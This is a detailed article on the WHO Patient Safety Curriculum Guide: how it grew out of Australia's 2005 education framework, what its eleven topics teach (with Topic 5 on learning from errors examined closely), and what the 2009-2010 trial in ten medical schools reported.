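# The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide and its adoption across countries

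## Why a shared patient safety curriculum was written

The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide is a free set of teaching materials from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO created it because students in the health professions spent years learning to treat disease but heard little about the harm that treatment can do. The first edition was published in 2009 for medical schools, and a second edition in 2011 added dentistry, midwifery, nursing and pharmacy. Both editions contain advice for teachers and eleven topics, which a school can teach separately or together.

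Patient safety is the field concerned with preventing harm caused by health care. According to WHO's fact sheet *Patient safety* (2023), health care harms about one patient in ten, and unsafe care leads to more than three million deaths a year. The field's basic unit of study is the adverse event, meaning harm to a patient that results from care and not from the underlying illness. *To Err is Human* (2000), a report from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, gives the example of a patient who has an operation, catches pneumonia in hospital and dies. The death is an adverse event in any case, but it was preventable only if staff made an error, such as failing to wash their hands or clean their instruments properly.

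Medical error became a public concern around 2000, largely through two reports. The Institute of Medicine, extrapolating from hospital studies in New York, Colorado and Utah, estimated that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Even the lower figure exceeded annual road deaths. In Britain, the Department of Health's *An organisation with a memory* (2000) estimated that adverse events harmed patients in about 10% of hospital admissions, or more than 850,000 times a year. Both reports argued that the way organisations arrange their work contributes to most serious failures, and that blaming the last person to touch the patient does little to prevent a repetition. If harm came mainly from systems, more clinical training would not be enough. Students also needed to learn about systems, which few medical schools taught.

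### What medical students learned before 2009

The fullest account of the earlier teaching is *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students*, a systematic review by Nie, Li and colleagues (2011). They searched seven databases, three of them Chinese, for studies between 1980 and the end of 2009 that reported what medical students gained from patient safety teaching. Of 1,481 records, seven met their criteria. Five came from the United States, two from Britain and none from China, where most of the reviewers worked.

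The seven courses had little in common. New York Medical College gave its third-year students four hours of teaching during a family medicine placement, and reached 572 students over three years. Jefferson Medical College taught the subject in one day, and Henry Ford Hospital spent an hour and a half on it during a clinical rotation. The University of Illinois at Chicago offered an optional thirty-hour course, and the study covered 18 students. The reviewers counted only one course, a five-hour one in Aberdeen, as part of the regular medical curriculum. No course covered all the accepted areas of the subject, and no study named a framework that the teachers had used to choose their content.

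Students generally knew more afterwards. Attitudes changed less consistently, and in the Aberdeen study they had not changed a year later. But the evidence is weak because only one study had a control group, every team wrote its own questionnaire, and none checked whether its questionnaire gave reliable answers. The studies measured students' knowledge, skills and attitudes, so they do not show whether any patient came to less harm.

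Two of the reviewers also disclosed a stake in WHO's guide, which the team recommended in its conclusions. Bruce Barraclough was the guide's expert clinical lead, and Mingming Zhang sat on its working party. A search of journals also misses teaching that schools didn't publish on. In *The WHO patient safety curriculum guide for medical schools*, their account of developing the guide, Walton, Woodward and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that many more schools taught patient safety than had published on it.

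Surveys of schools avoid that second problem, at least for North America, but their results differ widely. In *Impact of Patient Safety Mandates on Medical Education in the United States*, Kane, Brannen and Kern (2008) searched a national database of medical courses. They found patient safety content at 13 of 125 American schools for the graduating classes of 2007 and 2008, and none for classes before 2004. They also found safety-related terms in the contents or index of 15 of 28 standard textbooks, using the latest editions. In *Patient safety education at U.S. and Canadian medical schools*, Alper, Rosenberg and colleagues (2009) surveyed the people in charge of students' hospital training in internal medicine. Of the 83 who replied in 2006, a quarter said their school had an explicit patient safety curriculum, while 72% thought medical school should include such instruction. Yet American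 Medical News (2010) reported that two-thirds of 126 medical schools told their accrediting body in 2007–08 that at least one required course included patient safety.

The most likely explanation is that the three inquiries measured different things. A school could answer yes to the accreditor if it gave one lecture on patient safety in a required course. Such a lecture is not an explicit curriculum, and it might not appear as a keyword in a database, a weakness that Kane's team acknowledged in their method. If this explanation is right, most American schools touched on the subject, but only a minority had planned how to teach it. Even in 2012, when Jain, Aiyer and colleagues repeated the internal medicine survey in *A National Assessment on Patient Safety Curricula in Undergraduate Medical Education*, fewer than half of North American schools had a formal curriculum. No comparable figures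 from the period exist for most of the world.

### What stood in the way

The most obvious obstacle was a lack of teaching time. In the guide, WHO (2009) described most medical curricula as "filled beyond capacity" and warned teachers that they would seldom find a free block of hours. A new subject must therefore replace existing material or fit into a course a colleague already runs.

Most medical teachers had never studied patient safety. They keep up to date through the usual channels of their own specialties, but patient safety draws heavily on other fields. These include human factors, the study of how people interact with tools, tasks and workplaces, and quality improvement methods from other industries. WHO observed that many good clinicians work safely by intuition and may not be able to explain what they do, perhaps because they regard talk of "systems" as the business of administrators.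 Patey, Flin and colleagues (2011), in *WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide for Medical Schools Evaluation Study*, also noted doubt among teachers about whether safety skills can be taught at all. Students could not easily make up for this lack of teaching themselves. WHO cited a study of 693 medical trainees who knew little about patient safety and could not identify the gaps in their knowledge.

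Educators also had to decide what to teach. Kane and colleagues found that American accreditation rules for hospital specialty training all mentioned patient safety in identical terms, but left each programme to decide what that obligation required. In Australia, *Improving safety and quality* (Walton and Elliott, 2006) argued that a major barrier was the lack of any framework describing what health professionals need to know. Walton had by then written such a framework, so this is partly an argument for her own work, but the seven unrelated courses in the systematic review support it.

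Each of these problems made the others worse. A lecturer who wanted to teach patient safety in 2005 had to learn an unfamiliar field, write a syllabus from scratch and then negotiate for teaching time with people who might not think the subject was necessary. A ready-made guide could plausibly shorten the first two steps.

The guide could do less about attitudes. WHO pointed to a medical culture that rewards treatment over prevention, so nobody gets credit for an adverse event that was avoided, and to a hierarchy in which experts speak and students listen. *Educating future leaders in patient safety* (Leotsakos, Ardolino and colleagues, 2014) listed further difficulties in poorer countries: weak educational infrastructure, a shortage of teaching materials, teachers who lacked skills or motivation, and too little money for higher education in the health professions. Much of the published case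 for the guide comes from the people who made it. Leotsakos worked in WHO's patient safety programme, and her co-authors included Walton and Barraclough.

### WHO and the limits of its authority

WHO works for its member states, whose delegates meet as the World Health Assembly. In 2002 the Assembly adopted a resolution on patient safety, which gave WHO a mandate to act. WHO can convene experts, publish guidance and press health ministries to adopt it, but it cannot set a university's syllabus. Universities and the national bodies that accredit courses and license graduates hold that power, and in many countries universities answer to a different ministry from the one WHO deals with.

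WHO could only recommend the guide, so it told teachers that they did not have to follow the outline and encouraged them to replace the case studies with local ones. A school could teach one topic, all eleven or none, and WHO had no means of penalising it. The guide's influence would depend on teachers finding it useful or on national authorities requiring it.

WHO's patient safety programme, then called the World Alliance for Patient Safety, was responsible for the guide and sponsored its writing in 2008. The programme's chair, Liam Donaldson, had also chaired the British expert group of 2000 as England's Chief Medical Officer.

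WHO wanted a guide that schools could use in all six of its regions: Africa, the Americas, the Eastern Mediterranean, Europe, South-East Asia and the Western Pacific. Patey and colleagues record that an international working group with members from each region reviewed the content as it developed, and that the evaluators later looked for trial schools in each region.

### The Australian framework of 2005

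Australia had already worked out much of the content the writers needed. The Australian Council for Safety and Quality in Health Care's *National Patient Safety Education Framework* (2005) describes what health workers need to know and do to keep patients safe. Australia's health ministers had set up the Council in 2000. Barraclough chaired it, and a team at the University of Sydney under Merrilyn Walton prepared the framework for it.

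The framework has seven learning areas: communicating effectively; identifying, preventing and managing adverse events and near misses; using evidence and information; working safely; being ethical; continuing learning; and specific issues, such as operations on the wrong patient and medication errors. These areas contain 22 learning topics, including one on involving patients and their carers. Each topic has a rationale, patient stories, and lists of the knowledge and performance expected at four levels. A person's level depends on their responsibilities, not their profession.

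| Level | Who needs it | What they should learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone, including cleaners, drivers and receptionists | Give patients and carers information when they need it |
| 2 | Staff who treat patients under supervision, and those senior to them | Communicate well and know why it matters to care |
| 3 | Managers, team leaders and senior clinicians | Create opportunities for staff to involve patients |
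| 4 | Chief executives, board members and other leaders of organisations | Develop strategies for including patients in planning services |

The entries below these objectives are quite concrete. At the first level of this topic, a worker should know how and when to call an interpreter and should check that the patient has understood.

The stories show why such ordinary things matter. In one, Caroline Anderson gave birth by caesarean in April 2001 and repeatedly complained of pain near the site of her epidural. Several doctors saw her over the following weeks. One thought there was a 30% chance of an abscess but did not write it down because he considered it obvious. Another agreed to see her and forgot. She died of an infection in May, aged 37. The coroner concluded that her doctors could and should have found the infection earlier. In the coroner's opinion, those who saw her after she returned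 home to the country had each assumed that somebody further along would catch any serious problem.

In *Developing a national patient safety education framework for Australia*, Walton, Shaw and colleagues (2006) described how they built the framework. They first reviewed the literature for activities related to patient safety and for evidence that those activities improved it. They grouped the activities into areas and topics, then searched each topic again until they found nothing new. After removing duplicates and impractical items, they sorted the rest into knowledge, skills, and attitudes or behaviours, and assigned each item to a level. Finally, they rewrote the lists as things a person should be able to do at work.

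The team had little literature on patient safety education to draw on. In January 2005, a search for "patient safety education" returned two articles, and one for "patient safety curriculum" returned three. The team relied mostly on descriptive studies, reports and expert opinion, with a bias towards hospitals, doctors and nurses, and got a good deal of the rest from consultation. It held a national meeting of 44 people and ten focus groups with more than 100 participants. It also interviewed over 120 health workers and managers at nine sites, asking whether they understood each item and already did it. The list for wider comment included more than 1,500 people and organisations. At least one outside expert checked each topic, and the team compared each piece of feedback with the evidence before changing the text.

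The framework had several advantages for WHO. It was free, and a school could use some of its topics without the others. Although it was written for an entire workforce, it also suited medical students, because its second level describes people who treat patients under supervision, as students do on the wards. Walton and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing it. Familiarity must have helped too, since Walton and Barraclough had leading roles in both projects.

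WHO's writers could borrow the framework's considered judgement about which competencies matter, but its focus groups and workplace interviews had all taken place in one wealthy country, Australia. Agreement among health workers there is not evidence that the same list suits a medical school in Ethiopia or Nepal, or that teaching it reduces harm anywhere. The framework also contained no lesson plans or slides, and its developers wrote in 2006 that the next task was to test ways of putting it into practice.

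## The 2009 guide for medical schools and how its topics work

A team at two Australian universities, Sydney and Monash, turned the framework into lessons, with Walton as editor. For each topic, a writer who knew the subject drafted a chapter using a common template, and the team reviewed the drafts in regular meetings. Barraclough chaired the international working group, whose members commented on the text and supplied case studies. WHO lists members from Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Canada, China, Israel, Malaysia, Myanmar, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, and one from the International Federation of Medical Students' Associations. A medical school in Burundi was the only institution from the African region, and Myanmar's health ministry the only one from the South-East Asia region. The group could identify case studies that didn't make sense outside hospitals in rich countries, but the writing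 and the framework remained Australian.

The team began with a guide for medical schools only, which Patey and colleagues describe as a pragmatic first step towards a guide for all health students. This focus did not quite suit the content, because nurses, pharmacists and doctors depend on one another to catch errors, and WHO advised schools to consider teaching some sessions to several professions together. In the foreword, Donaldson called the guide "only a start" and announced a plan to adapt it for other professions, which WHO carried out in 2011.

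The guide has two publication dates. Patey and colleagues report that it was released online in February 2009 and downloaded more than 1,000 times in the next six months. WHO's catalogue gives 10 October 2009, without explanation. The earlier date fits the text, which cites a website that the writers visited in late November 2008. In September 2009, *Putting safety on the curriculum*, an article in the *BMJ*, described the guide as still on trial, with a final version possible by the end of 2010. Schools could therefore first use the guide in February 2009.

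### From 22 learning topics to eleven

The guide covers 16 of the framework's 22 learning topics, merged into ten. Some of the ten combine many of the original topics. Topic 6, on clinical risk, draws on seven, including those on complaints, fatigue and fitness to practise.

According to WHO, the writers left out consent, evidence-based practice, and workplace learning and teaching because medical schools probably covered them already, but they offered no survey to support that assumption. They left out information technology because some schools and hospitals had far less of it than others. They also left out continuity of care without giving a specific reason, although the teamwork topic touches on handover. This omission is surprising because the framework on which the guide is based includes Caroline Anderson's story.

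The eleventh topic, infection control, was new. WHO was running a global infection control campaign and wanted the guide to be consistent with it. It also had a project on safe surgery. These existing programmes clearly helped to shape the list of topics, but the choice was also easy to defend because infections, surgery and medicines together account for a large share of adverse events.

| Topic | What students learn |
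|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | How much harm health care causes, and why blaming individuals does little to prevent it |
| 2. Human factors | How tools, tasks and surroundings affect people's work, and how better design reduces error |
| 3. Systems and complexity | Why a patient's safety depends on many people and services, and not on one clinician's skill |
| 4. Being an effective team player | How teams share information and decisions, with the patient as a member |
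| 5. Understanding and learning from errors | Why people make errors, and how to report and analyse them |
| 6. Understanding and managing clinical risk | How to recognise, assess and report hazards, including one's own unfitness to work |
| 7. Quality improvement methods | How to measure a process of care, change it and test whether the change helped |
| 8. Engaging with patients and carers | How to involve patients in their care and speak honestly to them after an adverse event |
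| 9. Infection control | How infections spread in health care, and how to prevent them |
| 10. Invasive procedures | How checks and guidelines prevent operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body |
| 11. Medication safety | How errors arise in prescribing and giving medicines, and how to avoid them |

Topic 1 introduces the field. Topics 2, 3 and 5 teach concepts that draw on psychology and engineering, which students can apply to a failure in any part of a hospital. Topics 4, 6, 7 and 8 teach ways of working, such as how to brief a team or talk to a patient after something has gone wrong. Topics 9, 10 and 11 are applied, and WHO recommended teaching them during ward or clinic placements, where students can practise what they learn.

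An example in the guide shows why a school might want to teach both the conceptual and the applied topics. A surgeon leaves the operating theatre to answer his phone, then returns and carries on in the same gloves. The patient's wound becomes infected. In Topic 9, students learn the precautions he ignored. In Topic 5, they ask why he ignored them, and the answer may be that the whole team routinely did so because nobody had shown them infection figures. In Topic 7, they learn how a hospital could collect those figures and test a remedy. A student who had taken only Topic 9 would know that the surgeon was wrong but have little idea how to prevent a recurrence. This mattered to WHO because infection rates were still rising despite hundreds of campaigns telling health workers to wash their hands.

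### How Part A helps a school find room

Part A, the teachers' half of the guide, runs to about 60 pages. Its first advice to schools is to find out what their students already learn before adding anything. WHO reprinted a grid that the University of Sydney had used for this. Each row describes one part of the course, and the teacher notes the year, any patient safety content already there, what else would fit, and how the school teaches and assesses it. In the sample row, a first-year ethics lecture on respect for patients' autonomy could also cover honesty after an adverse event. This mapping can also uncover teaching that nobody has written down, such as lessons students pick up in hospital.

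The map also shows which colleagues the organiser will need help from. WHO suggested approaching them through a survey, a focus group, individual meetings, a round table, or a seminar of at least half a day. Other faculties could fill gaps in expertise. For instance, an engineer might teach human factors and a pharmacist medication safety. WHO expected disagreement over what to include and thought it better to compromise and start something than to debate at length. A pilot would give sceptical colleagues time to get used to the idea.

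Where the patient safety material should go depends on how the degree is structured. In a traditional degree, students finish the basic sciences before they concentrate on clinical work. For these schools, WHO's model was a separate patient safety subject in the final years, though introductory ideas could appear earlier in courses such as ethics or public health. In an integrated degree, students learn science and clinical skills together from the start, and a separate subject could extend over all four years, with Topics 1 and 2 in the first year, 3 and 5 in the second, 4, 7, 9 and 10 in the third, and 6, 8 and 11 in the fourth.

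A school could also teach patient safety without making it a separate subject. Teachers could devote whole sessions of existing courses to it or add small elements of it to sessions on other topics. A class on inserting an intravenous line, for example, could include sterile technique, safe disposal of needles and a conversation with the patient about the risk of infection.

WHO considered integration educationally ideal but warned that it spreads the material among more teachers, which makes delivery harder to coordinate. It therefore recommended that schools keep a detailed record of where and how they taught each element. If an accrediting body asked, a school should be able to send an observer to a session where patient safety was being taught. Schools with such records could have answered the American surveys of the previous decade much more consistently.

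To prepare teachers, WHO recommended workshops, guest speakers and written notes for tutors. It also wanted teachers to examine their own habits, because students copy what they see. A lecture on identifying patients does little good if the students then watch a doctor rush through the name check. The advice for students who see poor practice is cautious, and WHO did not expect them to risk their careers to change the system. If a senior doctor fails to clean his hands between patients, a student can ask someone what the correct technique is, say nothing but wash properly, or raise the matter respectfully with the doctor. WHO also warned that too much talk of harm can demoralise a class, and advised teachers to pair each problem with something students can do about it.

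For assessment, Part A uses the four levels that the medical educator George Miller described in 1990: a student knows something, knows how to do it, shows how, and does it in practice. Each level needs a different kind of test. Multiple-choice questions can test whether students know which medicines most often cause errors, but an examiner has to watch students wash their hands to see whether they can do it correctly. This usually happens in an objective structured clinical examination, a circuit of short simulated cases. WHO wanted schools to add patient safety to existing examinations because it feared that students would treat safety as an extra if it were tested separately.

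The last chapter of Part A proposes that schools share an online library, a bank of virtual cases and a stock of examination questions, so that the few specialists in the field would not keep duplicating one another's work. The guide did not include any of these.

### Topic 5 from beginning to end

Topic 5, on learning from errors, fills ten pages and has the same main components as the other topics. Its objective is for students to understand the nature of error and how health care can learn from it. WHO divides the outcomes into knowledge and performance. Students should be able to explain the terms error, violation, near miss and hindsight bias. They should also know the ways to learn from errors, take part in the analysis of an adverse event and practise strategies for reducing errors.

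#### What students need to know

The teaching text begins with a simple definition: an error happens when someone tries to do the right thing but does the wrong thing. It may be an action or an omission, and it need not harm anyone. WHO then uses a classification by James Reason, a British psychologist known for his work on human error:

- A slip is a visible action that goes wrong, such as pressing the wrong button on a machine.
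- A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to give a medicine.
- A rule-based mistake comes from applying the wrong rule, as when a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis and so starts the wrong treatment.
- A knowledge-based mistake tends to happen when a clinician meets an unfamiliar situation and chooses the wrong course.

Slips and lapses happen when a person fails to carry out a sound plan, while mistakes happen when the plan is wrong. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. For example, a clearer label on a button may prevent a slip, but it will not help a doctor who has misunderstood the illness.

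A violation is a deliberate departure from an accepted rule or standard. The guide is inconsistent here, because it defines errors as unintended and then describes violations as errors that people commit deliberately. A teacher would have to resolve this before asking students to explain both terms. The guide's glossary defines a near miss as an incident that did not cause harm. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge care more harshly after learning that it ended badly. Students need to understand it because most errors do no harm, so an inquiry that starts only from bad outcomes will miss many of them.

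Much of the remaining knowledge concerns the students themselves. They are more likely to make errors when a task is unfamiliar, when they are in a hurry, or when nobody checks their work. Fatigue is another risk. WHO cites a 2004 study by Landrigan and colleagues at a Boston hospital, in which junior doctors made serious mistakes substantially more often on schedules with frequent shifts of 24 hours or more than on schedules with shorter shifts. Students learn the acronym HALT as a reminder to take care when they are hungry, angry, late or tired.

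#### What students need to do

The performance section covers two ways for an organisation to learn. The first is incident reporting, in which staff record events that harmed a patient or could have done. Staff report more willingly when they can do so anonymously, get prompt feedback and see that their reports lead to improvements. They report less when managers criticise whoever was closest to the event.

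Hospitals generally reserve root cause analysis for the most serious cases. WHO took its version from the United States Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. A team from several professions keeps asking what happened and why until it has examined every part of the process. The team considers training, staffing, equipment, communication and rules, then proposes changes. Any question of individual discipline goes to a separate process. Students can take part in an analysis or observe one.

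The personal strategies are more modest. Students should eat and sleep properly, learn their surroundings, build checks into their routine, rehearse unfamiliar procedures in their heads and ask when they do not know something.

#### The cases

The main case concerns vincristine, a cancer drug that doctors must give only into a vein. Injecting it into the spine by mistake usually kills the patient. The guide reprints a July 2007 alert in which WHO counted 55 reports of this error since 1968, despite repeated warnings.

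One of the examples comes from Spain in October 2005. A 58-year-old woman with lymphoma was due to have a spinal injection. Vincristine arrived in a package with two other drugs, and nothing on the solutions showed how to give them. The haematologist was busy and asked for help from a doctor who had not done the procedure recently, and the nurse assisting him was not familiar with it. The doctor had injected about 2 ml from the wrong syringe when he noticed its size and stopped. The patient died about 100 days later.

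A class could begin by classifying the doctor's error, which looks like a slip, since he meant to inject one drug and injected another. That label explains very little, because the packaging, the missing instructions and the choice of staff all made the slip more likely. A good root cause analysis would include looking for ways to change them. The other examples, from Hong Kong, the United States and Australia, make it unlikely that the problem is one careless doctor.

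In the second case, a nurse in an operating theatre points out that a sedated patient is still wearing a contact lens, and the team removes it before giving the anaesthetic. Lorelei Lingard, a working group member from Toronto, supplied the story, which gives students an example of speaking up that worked.

#### Teaching, slides and assessment

Teachers can choose between simulation, small-group discussion and an interactive lecture. The suggested activities cost little. Students might keep a journal of errors they see, discuss a case from a newspaper or listen to a respected senior doctor describe their own mistakes. On placement, they could find out which errors are most common on their ward and what the staff do to prevent them.

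The slides follow the text closely, and numbers in the margin, running up to 27, show which slide goes with which passage. WHO issued the set separately, and the catalogue entry for WHO's *Topic 05* (2010) gives a date of 20 February 2010. According to the guide, lectures are "not usually the best way to teach students about patient safety". It advises anyone who does lecture to allow time for discussion, adapt the slides to local conditions and leave out those that do not apply.

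WHO suggests assessing students through multiple-choice questions, essays, discussion of a case or self-assessment. The most demanding option is for a group of students to lead an investigation of a real or mock adverse event. This also best matches the performance outcomes, because multiple-choice questions can test knowledge of the four terms but not whether a student can conduct an inquiry without looking for someone to blame. Topic 5 has only one sentence on evaluating the teaching, although in Part A WHO devotes a full chapter to it and promises standard evaluation tools.

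The appendix provides sample examination questions that teachers could use with several topics. In one, a student in an operating theatre hears the surgeon say that he will operate on the right knee, but remembers the patient complaining about her left. In another, the student must talk to a patient after an operation that went less smoothly than planned. This second question needs correction before use. The student's instructions describe a hernia repair, while the instructions for the actor playing the patient are about an appendix. The examiner's six criteria carry two marks each, but the form gives a maximum of ten. Part A also wrongly directs teachers to Topic 11 for sterile precautions, when infection control is Topic 9. WHO called the topics "ready-to-teach", and they were much closer to that than the Australian framework, but teachers still had to check the material for errors.

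### Fitting Topic 5 into an existing course

Many medical schools teach partly through problem-based learning, in which a small group works through a clinical case with a tutor. WHO showed how to include medical error in such a case without adding a session. In the original version, a 15-year-old named Jeremy arrives at a clinic with noisy breathing, a swollen face and an itchy rash. Students work out that he is having a severe allergic reaction, study its mechanism and decide how to treat him.

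The revised version adds a few sentences. Jeremy's father explains that his son once reacted the same way to penicillin and must never have it again. That morning a doctor prescribed amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for Jeremy's runny nose, sore throat and fever. Students still diagnose and treat the reaction, but they also ask how a boy with a known allergy came to receive the drug, why the doctor prescribed an antibiotic for what was probably a virus, and what to tell the family. The tutor needs one or two extra learning objectives, such as listing ways to avoid giving patients medicines that may harm them.

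A school with an integrated four-year degree could build the rest of the topic around that case. WHO's model timetable puts Topic 5 in the second year, alongside the topic on systems. Students could discuss slips, lapses and mistakes first, and Jeremy's case later that term. For the fourth year, WHO suggested a lecture on medication safety, a workshop on giving drugs safely and another case, in which several factors combine to cause one medication error. Students on placement could attend a root cause analysis, and the school could add an item on error to an existing practical examination.

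The gap between the second and fourth years is a weakness in such a plan, because students who hear about medication errors long before they can do anything about them may lose interest or confidence. To address this, WHO suggested that the second-year lecturer tell students about the later workshop and that the workshop tutor refer back to the lecture.

In a traditional degree, students would learn most of this only after reaching the wards. Teachers could then cover the topic in paediatrics, using a medication error in a child, or in general medicine or obstetrics with a suitable case. The principles are the same in every department, but teachers can change the setting of a case. For example, a teacher whose hospital has no intensive care unit should move any case set in one to a ward the students know, change the staff if necessary, and ask a colleague whether the result makes sense.

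Jeremy's case alone would not cover Topic 5, because it gives students no practice in reporting an incident and does not require a root cause analysis. A school that rewrote only this case could truthfully report that it had used the guide, even though its students might still be unable to tell a slip from a mistake.

### Why WHO made the topics separate, and what it cost

Each topic has enough material for a 60- to 90-minute session, so all eleven would take 11 to 16.5 hours. That is a small part of a medical degree, but it is a lot to ask of a school with a full timetable. A single session is easier to negotiate. WHO also offered each topic as a separate file on its website, so a teacher could download one and try it in an existing class.

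WHO could only recommend the guide, so a school that had to adopt all of it or none might well have adopted none. In *Putting safety on the curriculum*, Walton argued that universities had little capacity to develop a curriculum in such a new field and that the guide gave them "a leg-up". Tim Crocker-Buqué, who chaired the British Medical Association's medical students committee, supported the aim but thought that a guide for the whole world had to be unspecific. His criticism applies better to the timetable than to the content. Topic 5 is quite specific about what students should learn, but no international guide could specify which class a particular school should shorten to make room for it.

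The main drawback is that a school may leave out some of the eleven topics. WHO could easily place infection control in microbiology and medication safety in pharmacology, where teachers already know much of the material. It admitted that areas newer to medicine would be harder to add to existing sessions and would probably need their own time. Human factors and systems are the clearest examples, and they are also the subjects a medical school is least likely to have a teacher for. A busy school therefore has good reason to choose the topics closest to what it already teaches, and those may add the least to what its students know.

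The topics also depend on one another more than the timetable implies. WHO calls Topic 4, on teamwork, "essential prior learning" for the three applied topics, and recommends some exposure to systems and error as well. Topic 5 refers readers to Topic 2 for situations that make errors likely, to Topic 3 for the harm that blame does, and to Topic 7 for more on root cause analysis. A teacher who downloaded only Topic 5 could teach a class from it but would miss part of the explanation.

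Part A does not recommend a minimum set of topics. WHO could have reduced the problem by recommending one, perhaps Topics 1, 4 and 5, and leaving schools free to add the rest. It would have been no more binding than the rest of the guide, but teachers could have cited it when colleagues proposed only a lecture on handwashing. Patey and colleagues later found that each of the eleven topics had been taught in at least one school in the first trial, so even the unfamiliar ones were teachable. This does not show that students at any one school received a rounded course.

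## The first trial in ten medical schools, 2009 to 2010

WHO commissioned a team at the University of Aberdeen to find out whether medical schools could use the guide and what students learned from it. The team included medical teachers and industrial psychologists, and some members had already run and studied their own patient safety course. The first trial ran from September 2009 to December 2010, and Patey and colleagues reported the results in August 2011. They collected data only from tutors and students, so the trial could not show whether patients came to less harm.

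### The schools

WHO recruited thirteen schools, with at least one from each of its six regions. Ten of them, in nine countries, taught some of the guide and returned data.

| WHO region | Medical school | Students in each year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gondar University, Ethiopia | 80 |
| Africa | Mekelle University, Ethiopia | 40 |
| Americas | University of Central Florida, United States | 40 |
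| Americas | Del Salvador University, Buenos Aires, Argentina | 60 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | King Saud bin Abdulaziz University for Health Sciences, Riyadh, Saudi Arabia | 40 |
| Europe | University of Aberdeen, Britain | 180 |
| Europe | Sackler Medical School, Tel Aviv University, Israel | 40 |
| South-East Asia | Patan Academy of Health Sciences, Kathmandu, Nepal | 50 |
| South-East Asia | Maulana Azad Medical College, New Delhi, India | 180 |
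| Western Pacific | University of Sydney, Australia | 240 |

Of the three schools that withdrew, two in the African region could not complete the evaluation in time, and one in the Americas could not get the teaching into its curriculum. The evaluators do not name them. *Putting safety on the curriculum*, from September 2009, lists Cardiff in Britain, Hawassa in Ethiopia and Manitoba in Canada among the pilot schools, but none of them returned data. Hawassa and Manitoba may be among the three that withdrew. Cardiff cannot be, because both European schools in the evaluators' count stayed to the end. WHO therefore seems to have lost at least one school that is not counted in the thirteen.

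Each school agreed to teach the compulsory Topic 1 and at least three other topics of its choice. Only five of the ten taught and evaluated four or more topics, and only eight returned data on Topic 1. Yet every school had named someone to lead the work and could call on WHO staff. Two were new medical schools and another was already revising its curriculum, which may have made it easier to find room for the topics. Since half the schools did not complete four topics in just over a year, an ordinary school with no deadline would probably take longer.

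### How the evaluators measured learning

The evaluators used different questionnaires for different topics. For Topics 1 and 5, students rated their own knowledge and attitudes before the teaching and again one to two months later. The team had developed these questionnaires earlier for students at Aberdeen. For Topics 6, 9, 10 and 11, students read short clinical scenarios before and after the teaching and answered questions about what they would do. The evaluators decided they could not write suitable scenarios for the remaining five topics, so students only gave their opinion of the teaching afterwards.

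The scenarios rely on the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain why people act as they do. To turn the theory into questions, the evaluators followed a manual for health researchers, *Constructing questionnaires based on the theory of planned behaviour* by Francis, Eccles and colleagues (2004). The theory has four main parts. Suppose a student is deciding whether to clean her hands between patients on a rushed ward round:

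- Her intention is how much effort she plans to make to do it. In the theory, this is the most direct cause of what she does.
- Her attitude is whether she thinks that doing it is worthwhile.
- The subjective norm is what she thinks that people who matter to her, such as the consultant leading the round, expect of her.
- Her perceived behavioural control is how far she thinks she can do it. The evaluators measured this partly as self-efficacy, meaning confidence in her own ability, and partly as control beliefs, meaning her sense of whether the decision is really hers.

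Attitude, subjective norm and perceived control together shape a student's intention to act. She may therefore know how to clean her hands and believe that she should, but still not intend to if the consultant never waits for her to do it.

The evaluators could not follow students from nine countries into their first jobs, so they used stated intentions as a proxy for later behaviour. Research on qualified staff gives this approach some support. *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour* (Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues, 2006) reviewed ten studies of 1,623 health professionals and found that intentions predicted clinical behaviour about as well as they predict behaviour in other people. A larger review, *Healthcare professionals' intentions and behaviours* (Godin, Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues, 2008), found that the theory accounted for about 35% of the variation in health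 professionals' behaviour. Its predictions were better when the professionals reported their own behaviour than when researchers measured it independently.

For example, in one hand hygiene study that Eccles and colleagues reviewed, nurses' intentions correlated at 0.39 with how often they said they cleaned their hands. The correlation with how often observers saw them do it was only 0.09, which is close to no relationship.

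Doctors who make specific plans after a course also often fail to complete them. For *Residents' intentions and actions after patient safety education* (2010), Jansma, Wagner and Bijnen interviewed 69 junior doctors in the Netherlands three months after a patient safety course. They had fully carried out 55% of their planned improvements, but only three of the nine plans to report incidents or learn from mistakes. The doctors blamed colleagues' attitudes, heavy workloads and hierarchy, among other things. Medical students have even less power over these conditions, and a first-year student may wait years for a chance to act on an intention.

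### What students reported

The percentages in this table are response rates, which range from 26% to 88%. They are estimates, because the evaluators knew how many students each school had enrolled but not how many came to class.

| Topic | Schools | Replies before | Replies after | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | 8 | 449 (51%) | 315 (36%) | Self-rated knowledge rose |
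| 2. Human factors | 5 | None | 322 (56%) | Students liked the teaching but many wanted it earlier |
| 3. Systems and complexity | 1 | None | 26 (65%) | Positive on average, with wide disagreement |
| 4. Teamwork | 2 | None | 134 (47%) | Students were neutral on whether they had improved |
| 5. Learning from errors | 5 (disputed) | 341 (62%) | 163 (30%) | Self-rated knowledge, confidence and most intentions rose |
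| 6. Clinical risk | 1 | 159 (88%) | 143 (79%) | Intentions rose |
| 7. Quality improvement | 2 | None | 85 (30%) | Generally positive |
| 8. Patients and carers | 2 | None | 259 (50%) | Mildly positive |
| 9. Infection control | 3 | 93 (33%) | 73 (26%) | Know-how and attitudes improved, but intentions did not |
| 10. Invasive procedures | 1 | 24 (60%) | 24 (60%) | Every measure rose |
| 11. Medication safety | 1 | 37 (61%) | 32 (53%) | Only self-efficacy rose |

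Patey and colleagues variously report that two, four and five schools taught Topic 5. Five is the most credible count, because they also list the number of questionnaires from each of five schools, and these add up to the correct total of 504. But one school supplied 337 of the questionnaires and another supplied three, so the result mostly reflects a single school.

Surprisingly, schools returned data on human factors and on errors more often than on familiar subjects such as infection control or medication safety. The evaluators did not ask why. The schools may have felt that they already covered infections and medicines, or their organisers may have been keen to try the newer material. However, only one school chose systems, which is just as unfamiliar.

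#### Knowledge and confidence

Before the teaching, students at all the schools rated their knowledge of patient safety as low. In Topic 1, the ratings rose at every school that returned questionnaires from before and after the teaching. Students also became more likely to agree that errors are common and that filling in reporting forms improves safety. They felt more able to talk to someone who had made an error.

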